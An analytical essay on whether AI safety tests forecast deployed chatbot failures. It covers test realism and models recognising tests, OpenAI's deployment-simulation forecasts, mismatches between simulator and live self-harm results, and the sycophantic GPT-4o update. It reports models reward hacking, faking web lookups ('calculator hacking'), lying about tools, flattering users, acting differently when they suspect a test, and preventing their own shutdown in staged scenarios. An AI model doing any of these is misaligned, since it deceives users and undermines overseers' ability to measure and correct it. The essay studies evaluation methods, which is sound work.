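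The same materials barely raised the win rate in a scenario where the agent could prevent its own shutdown. The rate stayed near 0% until the researchers rewrote the seed, which raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials brought it to 19.3%. When the grader compared pairs of real transcripts, it also tended to pick the harmful ones as tests. Separately, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned a test in about 1% of their responses to real harmful requests. So *U* is not zero for such requests, but it seems far lower than *T* in the staged scenarios, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 often mentioned a test more than 80% of the time.

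Chat tests have proved harder to disguise. In a companion experiment on sycophancy audits, the simulated user could use a model that imitated real users' messages. The win rate for opening messages rose from 23% to 47%, almost to the level of guessing, but the win rate for whole transcripts did not improve. Unnatural user behaviour came up less often in the grader's reasoning, but the harmful subject and the overly neat development of the story still came up. Real people in crisis rarely escalate in tidy steps, so a conversation that does can look artificial even after a convincing first message.

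A more compute-intensive technique has the target model criticise drafts of the simulated user's messages and choose the most realistic version. With two rounds of revision in each of four parallel attempts, the win rate tripled for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, though it stayed below 50%, and mentions of testing fell by about half. Scores for concerning behaviour rose slightly for the two Claude models and fell slightly for GPT-5.5. The researchers suggest that the Claude models' scores rose because more natural conversations made them more likely to give in to pressure, and that GPT-5.5's scores fell because the scenarios became less harmful.

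### What an unchanged failure rate implies

If a test becomes more realistic and the failure rate stays the same, this suggests that the model's suspicion that it was being tested wasn't affecting the score. The coding audits give this some support. A model that cheated much less whenever it noticed crude signs of a test should have cheated more once the researchers removed many of them, and a very large effect would probably have shown up.

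With only 50 audits of each kind, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. For example, if the true rate of reward hacking had doubled from 20% to 40% (invented figures), it would have missed the change about four times in ten.

The win rate may also overstate how much the target's suspicion fell. The grader compares two transcripts and knows that one is a test, while the target sees one conversation and gets no such hint. At a win rate of 32.8%, the grader still identified the test about two-thirds of the time. Kissane and colleagues mention that a model might change its behaviour only when it is at least 99% confident about whether it is in a test. Somewhat more realistic audits might then not change its behaviour until its confidence crossed that threshold.

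In the invented example at the start, suppose making the test more realistic cuts the share of conversations that arouse the model's suspicion from 80% to 50%. The failure rate in the test rises from 2.8% to 4%, still well below the 6% in use. Detecting that rise with reasonable confidence would take about 3,600 conversations from each version of the test. A small study would most likely find no significant change, even though the original test missed more than half of the failures.

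The result also covers only one kind of misbehaviour, reward hacking. A coding agent may edit an impossible test out of a habit acquired in training, whether or not anyone seems to be watching. A model's decision to help a user plan a crime could depend much more on whether it believes the user is real. The unchanged rate of reward hacking is therefore weak evidence about how models behave with a simulated user who presses for harmful help.

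How much a developer should spend on realism depends on what the test is for. When researchers gave Petri's simulated user more turns and more chances to rewind, at about the same cost as the critique and revision, the worst branches showed more concerning behaviour but were less realistic. The extra attempts seem the better use of money for finding failures in current models, but they don't remove the bias in estimated failure rates that arises when a model suspects it is being tested.

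## How well did test results forecast the failures of released models?

Test results can be expected to forecast failures poorly because the conversations are selected, the users are artificial and models can recognise the tests. A developer can measure how accurate the forecasts are by writing them down before release and counting the failures afterwards. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI in the fullest published study of the question. OpenAI supplied the models, the conversations and the graders, so outsiders can't check the counts.

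The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they respond. The sample includes only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. It leaves out business accounts, coding agents and any conversation with an attached file, so the results describe ordinary text chat.

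The researchers tracked 20 categories of failure for GPT-5.4. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search.

### The five steps of deployment simulation

1. Take a uniform random sample of the points at which a user had just sent the current model a message. Keep the conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
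2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each category, and count the failures. The share of responses that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on production traffic and compare the rates.

For violent wrongdoing (help with violent crime), the graders found failures in 15.9 of every 100,000 responses that GPT-5.4 wrote in the replay, the same rate as in production. Few other forecasts were that close.

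### Turning Challenging Prompts scores into forecasts

The researchers compared deployment simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One uses the rate of each failure in the previous model as the forecast for the new model. The other uses Challenging Prompts, whose scores OpenAI already publishes for nine of the disallowed-content categories.

To turn these scores into forecasts of failure rates in use, the researchers fitted a line for each category:

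log *q* = *α* log *x* + *β*

Here *x* is the share of Challenging Prompts that a model failed, and *q* is its failure rate in production. Halving the test failures halves the forecast if *α* is 1 and leaves it unchanged if *α* is 0. The researchers estimated *α* and *β* from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so each line is fitted to only three points. They then used GPT-5.4's test score to forecast its failure rate in production.

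The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the researchers calculated the failure rate for *K* failures in *N* responses as (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1). This adjustment was needed for non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4 failed none of the test items. From that result, the line forecast 0.7 failures per 100,000 responses in production, but the actual rate was 11.4. Deployment simulation had forecast 12.0.

Refitting the lines to the paper's rounded figures gives a slope, *α*, of about −1 for sexual content, because the test and production rates moved in opposite directions at both of the earlier releases. The line therefore forecasts a lower production rate for a model that does worse in the test. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2, so the line forecast a fall from 88.7 to 53.9 per 100,000, but the rate rose to 110.2. The refitted line for violent wrongdoing also has a negative slope.

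Scores can also change when the model has hardly changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives GPT-5.1 a failure rate of 16.3% for non-violent wrongdoing, while the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published seven weeks later, gives it 1.0%. OpenAI notes that it tests the latest versions of earlier models, so GPT-5.1 may have changed, but a difference that large probably comes from the test items or the grader. According to the later card, GPT-5.5 appeared to get worse on hate because the grader mistakenly marked it down for translating hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow.

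### Did the tests predict the direction of change?

The easiest forecast to check is whether a failure becomes more or less common when one model replaces another. The failure rate in production changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of 27 cases (nine failure categories across three replacements).

| | Changes of at least 1.5 times | All changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | 12 of 13, or 92% (67–99%) | 20 of 27, or 74% (55–87%) |
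| Challenging Prompts | 7 of 13, or 54% (29–77%) | 16 of 27, or 59% (41–75%) |

The bracketed ranges are 95% Wilson intervals, which the paper doesn't give. They treat the cases as independent, but the same nine categories recur at each replacement, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each appear in two of the comparisons, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

Because both methods forecast the same cases, the ones where they disagreed are more informative. Deployment simulation was right and Challenging Prompts wrong on five of the 13 larger changes, and the reverse never happened. Two equally good methods would produce a split that lopsided about 6% of the time.

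Three of those five cases involve extremism. Every model scored 100% on the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, and the paper counts that as a miss. A developer who relied on the test would have had no warning, but this shows that the extremism prompts had become too easy, not that they predicted a change in the wrong direction. Without extremism, the results are 9 of 10 for deployment simulation and 7 of 10 for Challenging Prompts.

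In the 14 cases with smaller changes, deployment simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports in its key points that the simulation predicted trends correctly 92% of the time, but doesn't mention there that this figure applies only to the larger changes.

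Two cases show what these results would have meant for a release decision.

| | Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on Challenging Prompts | 1.8% to 4.1% | 6.6% to 3.9% |
| Deployment simulation, per 100,000 | 26.1 to 14.3 | 56.2 to 37.8 |
| Production, per 100,000 | 35.2 to 19.7 | 53.0 to 88.7 |

A developer relying on Challenging Prompts would have expected GPT-5.1 to fail more than twice as often as GPT-5 on violent wrongdoing. In production, the failure rate fell by almost half. Deployment simulation underestimated both rates but predicted the size of the fall almost exactly, because an error that affects both replays equally cancels out when the two simulated rates are compared.

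On sexual content, both methods predicted that the failure rate would fall by roughly a third or more, but in production it rose by two-thirds. Both methods draw on conversations that people had with earlier models, so a change in what users ask for could make both predictions wrong at once, and a developer could easily have mistaken their agreement for confirmation.

### Did the forecast rates beat a guess of no change?

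OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the study, reports that the forecasts had a median multiplicative error of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. Across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

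That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some failures are always about a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the outcome. In the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the correlation was 0.88 for deployment simulation and 0.87 for the guess that failure rates would not change. The median error was about 1.5 for both.

The table shows some individual forecasts, in failures per 100,000 responses. "Fabricated facts" means presenting something as true when the model's reasoning indicates that it isn't. "Emotional reliance" means encouraging unhealthy dependence on the chatbot.

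| Category | GPT-5.2 in production (no-change guess) | Deployment simulation | Challenging Prompts | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | – | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | – | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | – | 322.3 |
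| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | – | 35.2 |

The best evidence for deployment simulation is its forecast for lying about tools. The rate more than tripled, and the forecast was almost exactly right. But forecasts were too low in eight of the 11 disallowed-content categories, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

For the formal comparison, the researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of failures. If a forecast gives a failure rate of *p*, and the graders then find *K* failures in *N* responses, the penalty per response is:

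−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

This penalty is lowest when *p* equals the observed rate. It gives more weight to common failures but does not account for how serious a failure is. The penalty for under-forecasting fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5 was about 40 times the penalty for under-forecasting extremism by a factor of 3.5, because fabricated facts were 70 times as common.

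Deployment simulation had a lower penalty than the no-change guess in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The study therefore does not support the researchers' main hypothesis, that their forecasts would beat that guess (*p* = 0.66). The average depends heavily on a few common kinds of dishonesty. In the 11 disallowed-content categories alone, the two methods performed almost equally well.

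The second hypothesis was that deployment simulation would forecast better than Challenging Prompts. It did so in six of nine categories, and its average advantage across all nine had a *p*-value of 0.047. To calculate this, the researchers reversed the signs of the nine category differences in every possible combination, which gives 512 averages. Of these, 24 were at least as favourable to deployment simulation as the real one. About three-quarters of the total advantage comes from non-violent wrongdoing and sexual content, where the fitted lines failed badly. The result may therefore reflect a poor way of converting scores into rates as much as a poor set of prompts.

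Williams and colleagues emphasise the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation came closer than the no-change guess in eight of them. This comparison favours the simulation because it includes only categories where the no-change guess is already known to be wrong. The simulation came closer in only three of the other nine categories. A developer can't tell before release which group a category will fall into.

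They can reasonably reply that a developer mainly needs warning of large changes, which a guess of no change can never give. A method that catches some of these changes is useful even if its average score is no better than the guess's. Its false alarms and missed increases then matter a great deal, and it did worse than the guess on three large changes: calculator hacking, emotional reliance and mental health.

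### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1, the model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had looked something up. This was the only significant new form of misalignment that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT during the study. Their automated search found it when they later replayed earlier conversations with GPT-5.1, so the method could have revealed the problem before release.

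This result is encouraging, but the behaviour was fairly common and the researchers already knew it existed. They describe the result as limited evidence that the search would find other failures.

They also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment more often than about 3 times per 100,000 responses, and their search of production traffic found none. The threshold follows from the sample size, because a behaviour that common should turn up about 20 times in 700,000 responses, with only about a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. But the calculation assumes that the search always finds a behaviour that occurs at least ten times, and one past success can't establish that.

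The researchers found calculator hacking but forecast its rate very badly. They expected it to fall from 11.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been wrong by a factor of only 3.2. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

### Where the errors came from

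A replay can go wrong because the technical environment differs from the real product, or because the old conversations differ from the ones the new model will have. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own period in service. Because these conversations match those in production, any gap between this replay and production comes from the environment, while any gap between it and the original forecast comes from the change in conversations.

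For GPT-5.4, the test environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without environment errors, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the tests and production used different software to generate responses, which they have since fixed. Tools are harder to fix, because a web search in a replay doesn't return what it would have returned to the user.

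That analysis covers only GPT-5.4, and the paper's figures suggest a different explanation for GPT-5.2. The table below compares three rates per 100,000 for GPT-5.2. The middle column comes from the paper's comparison of GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. It appears to show results from replaying GPT-5.2 on its own users' conversations, though the paper doesn't say so explicitly.

| Category | Forecast from GPT-5.1's conversations | Replay on GPT-5.2's own conversations | Production |
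|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 6.2 | 26.2 | 24.9 |
| Sexual content | 37.8 | 100.3 | 88.7 |
| Self-harm | 1.3 | 6.2 | 5.0 |

If that reading is right, the replay environment worked well in these categories, and the forecasts failed because people had different conversations with GPT-5.2. This would also explain why both methods missed the rise in sexual content. Better software can't fix this kind of error. Using the most recent conversations should help, as the researchers suggest, but it can't capture requests that people start making only after the new model is released.

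### The preregistration and its amendment

Preregistration means publishing the forecasts and the method of scoring them before seeing the outcome, so that nobody can adjust either to fit it. The researchers preregistered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026. They say this was before the release, though the dates of their measurement window imply a release on 5 March.

After the release, the team made the replay environment more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. They report that nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day. The scoring rule, categories and hypotheses stayed the same.

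After seeing the results, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes. One was in the code that produced the Challenging Prompts forecasts, and correcting it improved those forecasts. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change guess look much worse than it was. They report the results at each stage.

| Forecasts | Better than the no-change guess | Better than Challenging Prompts |
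|---|---|---|
| Registered on 6 March | 11 of 20 categories, *p* = 0.64 | 7 of 9 categories, *p* = 0.13 |
| Revised on 20 April | 12 of 20, *p* = 0.20 | 8 of 9, *p* = 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20, *p* = 0.66 | 6 of 9, *p* = 0.047 |

Both corrections weakened the case for deployment simulation, and the researchers deserve credit for making and disclosing them. They also say the final comparison with Challenging Prompts should not count as confirmatory, even though *p* is below 0.05. The original forecasts, the only ones registered before the revision, did not clearly beat either alternative. In its announcement, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered and doesn't mention the revision.

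In the system card published with GPT-5.4 in March, OpenAI forecast that the model would do better than GPT-5.2 in eight of the 11 disallowed-content categories and worse in three. The production rates that Williams and colleagues later reported moved in the forecast direction in only four of the 11. This tally is not OpenAI's own, and it is rough because the rates in the two documents come from different samples and software versions, and some of the changes were small.

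The card concluded that the release was "unlikely to produce very significant increases in disallowed or misaligned behavior". Emotional reliance then rose by a factor of 2.5 and lying about tools by a factor of 3.2. OpenAI also expected production rates to be lower than the forecasts, because the product has safeguards that the replay lacked, but the measured rate was higher than forecast in 10 of the 11 categories.

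### Later releases and outside checks

OpenAI hasn't repeated the GPT-5.4 check on later models, so that single result matters more than it otherwise would. OpenAI used the method again in April to make forecasts for GPT-5.5, warning that the system was "still experimental" and sometimes had significant biases. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, reports that those forecasts couldn't be fairly compared with later production rates because the simulation software had changed so much.

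The newer software reproduces a known deployment more closely. When GPT-5.5 continued its own users' conversations, the median error was 1.2. This measures only the replay environment, not how well the method works when users bring a new model different conversations.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, OpenAI forecast about 40% more disallowed sexual content than with GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health. It found no other significant change. Comparing these forecasts with production rates would be a second forward-looking test, if OpenAI keeps the graders and software fixed this time.

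No independent replication seems to exist. An outside team would need access to a developer's private conversations and to the model before release. OpenAI has tried the method on the public WildChat conversations, which outsiders could also use, but that test was not independent either. Detailed criticism is also scarce. Williams and colleagues posted a summary on a discussion forum, but the only question in the exchange that followed was about when models mention being tested, not the accuracy of the forecasts.

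### Has anyone checked a simulator this way?

The study provides less evidence about simulated users than its title might suggest. In both Challenging Prompts and deployment simulation, the new model adds a single response to a real conversation, and no user replies or tries again. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures.

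The result of 7 in 13 therefore can't be applied to Petri or to OpenAI's dynamic benchmarks. Tests with simulated users might predict failures better, because they can reach ones that occur only after a long exchange, or worse, because simulated users don't write like real people and the model may detect the difference.

No developer appears to have published the same check for a multi-turn simulator. The closest alternative is to compare figures from OpenAI's documents. OpenAI gives simulator scores for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in three categories, and Williams and colleagues give production rates for the same categories.

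| Category | Failures with simulated users, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Failures in production per 100,000, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 4.5% to 2.3% | 5.1 to 3.7 |
| Mental health | 2.5% to 1.5% | 3.5 to 5.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 4.7% to 1.5% | 12.6 to 32.1 |

With simulated users, GPT-5.4 failed less often in all three categories, but in production only self-harm failures became less common. The production changes in self-harm and mental health are small enough to be chance, given how few such failures the graders found. The rise in emotional reliance failures is too large to be chance. They became 2.5 times as common in production, while their rate with simulated users fell by two-thirds.

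This is one clear case from one release, and the two measurements differ in more than whether the user is simulated or real. The simulator score counts every response in a conversation designed to be difficult, while the production figure counts one response from each sampled conversation. The graders may also use different thresholds. GPT-5.4 could have become better at handling a persistent, needy user but worse in the much more common mild conversations, which OpenAI's simulator never produces. Deployment simulation, which includes mild conversations, also forecast a small fall in emotional reliance, so a better mix of conversations did not prevent the error.

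A proper check would need to use the same grader for simulated and production conversations, and to cover many more releases. OpenAI could run this check, since it already runs the simulator on each new model and has measured all three failures in production.

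## What does it mean when the simulator and live measurements disagree?

OpenAI published results from live traffic alongside its offline scores for five ChatGPT updates between October 2025 and August 2026. The results cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, the subjects it now tests with simulated users. In both March and August 2026, self-harm failures became about three times as common in the simulator, but OpenAI saw no increase among real users. One of the measurements may be wrong, both may be right, or the live experiment may have been too small to detect an increase.

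### The series from October 2025 to August 2026

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI was not yet using simulated users to test this, so its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores on Challenging Prompts. The share of acceptable responses rose from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental health and from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance, so failures fell by 90% and 95%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports smaller drops in live traffic, of 65% and about 80%.

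Both measurements showed an improvement, but it was larger in the offline test. This is unsurprising, because the hard cases in the test left the most room to improve. Self-harm failures in live traffic also fell by 65%, but OpenAI had introduced extra safeguards along with the new model, so the model may not account for the whole drop.

GPT-5.1 followed in November, in a quick version (Instant) and one that reasons for longer (Thinking). OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) adds early results from live experiments.

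| Subject and model | Failures on Challenging Prompts, old model to new | Early live result |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health, Instant | 5.6% to 11.7% | slightly better, low confidence |
| Mental health, Thinking | 53.4% to 31.6% | slightly better, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance, Instant | 1.4% to 5.5% | worse, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance, Thinking | 18.8% to 21.5% | better, high confidence |
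| Self-harm instructions, Instant | 5.7% to 5.0% | no change, low confidence |
| Self-harm instructions, Thinking | 2.1% to 5.0% | better, low confidence |

(The live self-harm results cover self-harm and suicide in general.)

The offline and live results clearly point in the same direction in only two of the six rows. Most of the live results are too uncertain to contradict the offline ones. OpenAI warns that the measurements have "wide error bars" because bad responses are so rare and the experiments so small. But the one live result it reports with high confidence contradicts the offline score.

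OpenAI attributes the disagreement to the two measurements capturing different things. Its offline dialogues are close to a worst case, since they are typically very long and already contain bad responses from earlier models. They therefore test whether a new model can respond well after another model has responded badly. The new model rarely faces that situation with real users, because it wrote the earlier responses in those conversations too.

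Simulated users remove this difference, since the target writes its whole side of the conversation. OpenAI introduced them with GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, but simulated and live results still disagreed. In the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), the model does worse on self-harm than GPT-5.2 Instant, both on fixed dialogues and with simulated users. Yet OpenAI says it saw no increase in undesirable self-harm responses during live experiments, and promises to "investigate the disparities between our offline evaluations and online testing".

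OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) contains almost the same passage, now covering all three subjects. There was less to investigate this time, as self-harm failures with simulated users had risen only from 7.6% to 8.7%. Emotional-reliance failures had risen from 0.5% to 3.7%, but OpenAI did not consider the change statistically significant. OpenAI seems to have carried the promise over from March.

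In August, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 on self-harm, a statistically significant drop from 0.967 for the model it replaced. In live experiments, OpenAI again saw no increase in bad responses on self-harm or the other two subjects, and it again promised to investigate.

| Self-harm failures with simulated users | May card | August card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2.4% | – |
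| GPT-5.3 Instant | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 8.7% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | – | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | – | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | – | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | – | 8.9% |

The failure rates for GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant roughly doubled between the two cards, and the ranking of the two models reversed. OpenAI warns that its graders, datasets and policies change over time, so only scores from the same card are comparable.

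OpenAI doesn't always publish live results with its simulator scores. Its July card for the first version of GPT-5.6 has none, although it reports a mental-health failure rate of 18.0% for GPT-5.5, up from 1.5% for GPT-5.4. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects, and that two smaller GPT-6 models did about as well as their predecessors. OpenAI gives no live results with these scores and does not discuss the disparities again.

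### How large would the live experiment have to be?

A live experiment can miss a real increase by chance, and the rarer the failure, the more responses it needs. The probability that it detects an increase of a given size is called its power. Let *p*₁ be the old model's failure rate and *p*₂ the new model's. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of graded responses needed in each group is about:

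*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. A starting rate of 5 per 100,000 is realistic for self-harm, since Williams and colleagues found about that rate for GPT-5.2 in production.

| True change in failures per 100,000 responses | Graded responses needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5 to 15 | 157,000 |
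| 5 to 8.3 | 960,000 |
| 5 to 6.5 | 4 million |
| 5 to 5.33 | 75 million |

If the new model fails three times as often as the old one, an experiment with 157,000 responses per group would find only about 8 failures with the old model and 24 with the new one. With 10,000 responses per group, the expected numbers are 0.5 and 1.5. About 38% of experiments of that size would find no more failures with the new model than with the old one, so OpenAI could truthfully report that it had observed no increase.

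These figures assume that the responses are independent, but each user in an experiment usually receives several. Someone in a crisis may get one bad response after another, while most users get none. If each user contributes *m* responses, the required number grows by a factor of:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

*ρ* is the correlation between responses to the same user. For a rare failure, it is roughly the chance that a second response to a user is bad if the first one was. With 20 responses per user and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. Detecting the rise from 5 to 15 then takes about 306,000 responses per group, from about 15,000 users. Grading only one response per user would avoid this correlation, but it would take 157,000 users per group.

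OpenAI does not give a confidence interval or the number of responses or users with any of these live results. It describes the GPT-5.1 experiments as relatively small and does not describe the size of the later ones. "No increase" could mean that the rate did not rise or that it rose too little to be significant.

Three consecutive reports of no increase are weaker evidence than they seem. If each experiment had only a 20% chance of detecting a real increase, all three would miss it about half the time. Unless the experiments were tiny, the reports are evidence against a very large increase, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how large without knowing the experiments' sizes.

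Collecting enough responses should be easy after launch, since a service with hundreds of millions of weekly users can produce 4 million responses in well under a day. The comparison would be less reliable, because the old and new models no longer serve users at the same time, and Williams and colleagues found that failure rates drift while a single model is in service. OpenAI could solve this by keeping a small group of users on the old model for a few weeks. OpenAI says it continues live measurements after launch, but the cards do not include the results for the disparities.

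### What could hide a real increase?

The simplest explanation is that conversations like the simulator's are rare. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the same share of responses answer such messages, and all of those messages are as difficult as the simulated conversations, an increase in their failure rate from 3.3% to 9.9% would raise the overall rate from 5 to 8.3 failures per 100,000 responses. If only one in ten is that difficult, the overall rate would rise to 5.33. An experiment would need nearly a million responses per group to detect the first change and 75 million to detect the second (see the table above).

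Both measurements could be right. The model could fail three times as often with persistent users in serious distress, and the average failure rate over all traffic would barely change. That would still affect many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about a million people on a service with 700 million users.

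A developer can look for such an increase by using a detector to flag conversations about suicide and comparing the models only on those. If the flagged conversations made up 0.05% of responses and contained all the failures, an overall rate of 5 failures per 100,000 responses would be a 10% failure rate among flagged responses, and 15 per 100,000 would be 30%. Grading 60 flagged responses from each model would then be enough. Finding those 60 would still take about 120,000 responses from each model, so this method reduces the grading much more than the traffic needed.

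Harm may also need longer exposure than the experiment allows. For example, a user's attachment to a chatbot might take months to develop. But this can't explain the self-harm result in the simulator, where the failures happened within a single conversation. Those failures might require at most a long conversation, and long conversations also occur in a short experiment, only less often, so the problem is again largely rarity. OpenAI could check this by comparing the two models at each conversation length.

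System-level safeguards could also explain the disagreement, because they operate in ChatGPT but OpenAI leaves them out of the simulated test. In October 2025, OpenAI described rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. If users in both groups are rerouted to the same safer model, the experiment compares that model with itself for those conversations. Rerouting 80% of the difficult conversations would cut a rise of 3.3 per 100,000 to about 0.7. The live result would then be a fair measure of the product, but it would not show the weakness in the original model.

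OpenAI does not say whether any rerouting took place during the 2026 experiments. It pointed to safeguards in ChatGPT when GPT-5.3 Instant also got worse on sexual content, but it did not suggest them as the explanation for self-harm. OpenAI had also expected safeguards to push production rates below the forecasts for GPT-5.4, but they did not. Running the simulator with the safeguards switched on would test this explanation directly. OpenAI seems able to do at least part of this, because it tests GPT-6 Astra on difficult self-harm conversations with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.

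The grader may also miss bad responses in live traffic. If it misses half of them with both models, a rise from 5 to 15 per 100,000 is measured as a rise from 2.5 to 7.5, and the experiment needs twice as many responses. If the grader also wrongly flags 20 acceptable responses per 100,000, the measured rates become 22.5 and 27.5, and the experiment needs about 1.6 million responses per group, ten times the original number.

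OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. Even expert clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

Grading errors that affect both models equally make an increase harder to detect but don't reverse it. The grader could miss the increase completely if the new model's bad responses were subtler than the old model's. For example, the new model might express sympathy while going along with a plan that the old model had openly encouraged. OpenAI could test for this by having the live grader label the simulator's transcripts. If the grader found the increase there, its mistakes would be a less likely explanation for the disagreement.

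### Could the simulator be wrong?

The simulated result may also be misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol looks worse because OpenAI compares it with the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, which has a failure rate of 3.3%, far below any other model in the August card. Sol's rate of 9.9% is lower than the May update's 14.8%. If the June model's score was partly luck, some of the increase from June to Sol is just a return to a more typical rate. Luna's similar increase does not rule this out, because it is measured against the same June score.

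The June update cut self-harm failures on Challenging Prompts from 12.5% to 6.3%, so its improvement was probably real. Sol's failure rate was almost the same, at 6.6%. Sol may therefore have kept the improvement in single responses and lost some of it in long conversations, or the simulator may have exaggerated the loss. The evidence for a real decline was stronger for GPT-5.3 Instant, because both kinds of offline test showed one.

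OpenAI doesn't give the size of the simulated tests either, but we can estimate it roughly from which changes it calls significant. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it treats a rise from 3.3% to 9.9% as significant, but not a rise from 1.1% to 3.9% in emotional reliance. If both tests were the same size and all the responses were independent, each test would have between about 110 and 240 responses per model. Failures cluster within conversations, so the actual tests are probably larger, but they seem to provide no more information than that number of independent responses would. A failure rate of 9.9% would then be uncertain by around 4 percentage points either way.

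The comparison could also be misleading if one model recognises the test more often than the other. A new model may look worse than its predecessor only because it suspects less often that it is being tested. OpenAI has not reported how often its models recognise these simulated conversations as tests.

The August results are weak evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is as safe on self-harm as the model it replaced. The relevant conversations are rare and the experiment was small, which is enough to explain the disparity even if neither grader made a mistake. The simulated failures would still be real. The results suggest that the threefold increase did not extend to ordinary traffic, though even this depends on how many responses OpenAI graded.

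### The GPT-4o update that passed both kinds of test

Offline and live tests can also agree and both miss a failure, as happened with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI explained the failure in a 2 May post, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*.

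According to that post, the offline evaluations generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the model in a live experiment seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on the release specifically measured sycophancy. Its live experiments tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two responses, and how much people used the model. These are poor measures of sycophancy because people often enjoy agreement. OpenAI took users' approval as evidence that the model was ready, even though it had trained the model partly to win that approval by adding the same kind of ratings as a reward. OpenAI believes the added reward weakened the main reward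 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A larger experiment would not have helped, because it would only have measured more precisely how much users liked the model. The failure was common enough to detect if someone had graded responses for sycophancy. For example, if the share of sycophantic responses had doubled from 5% to 10% (invented figures), grading about 430 responses from each model would have been enough.

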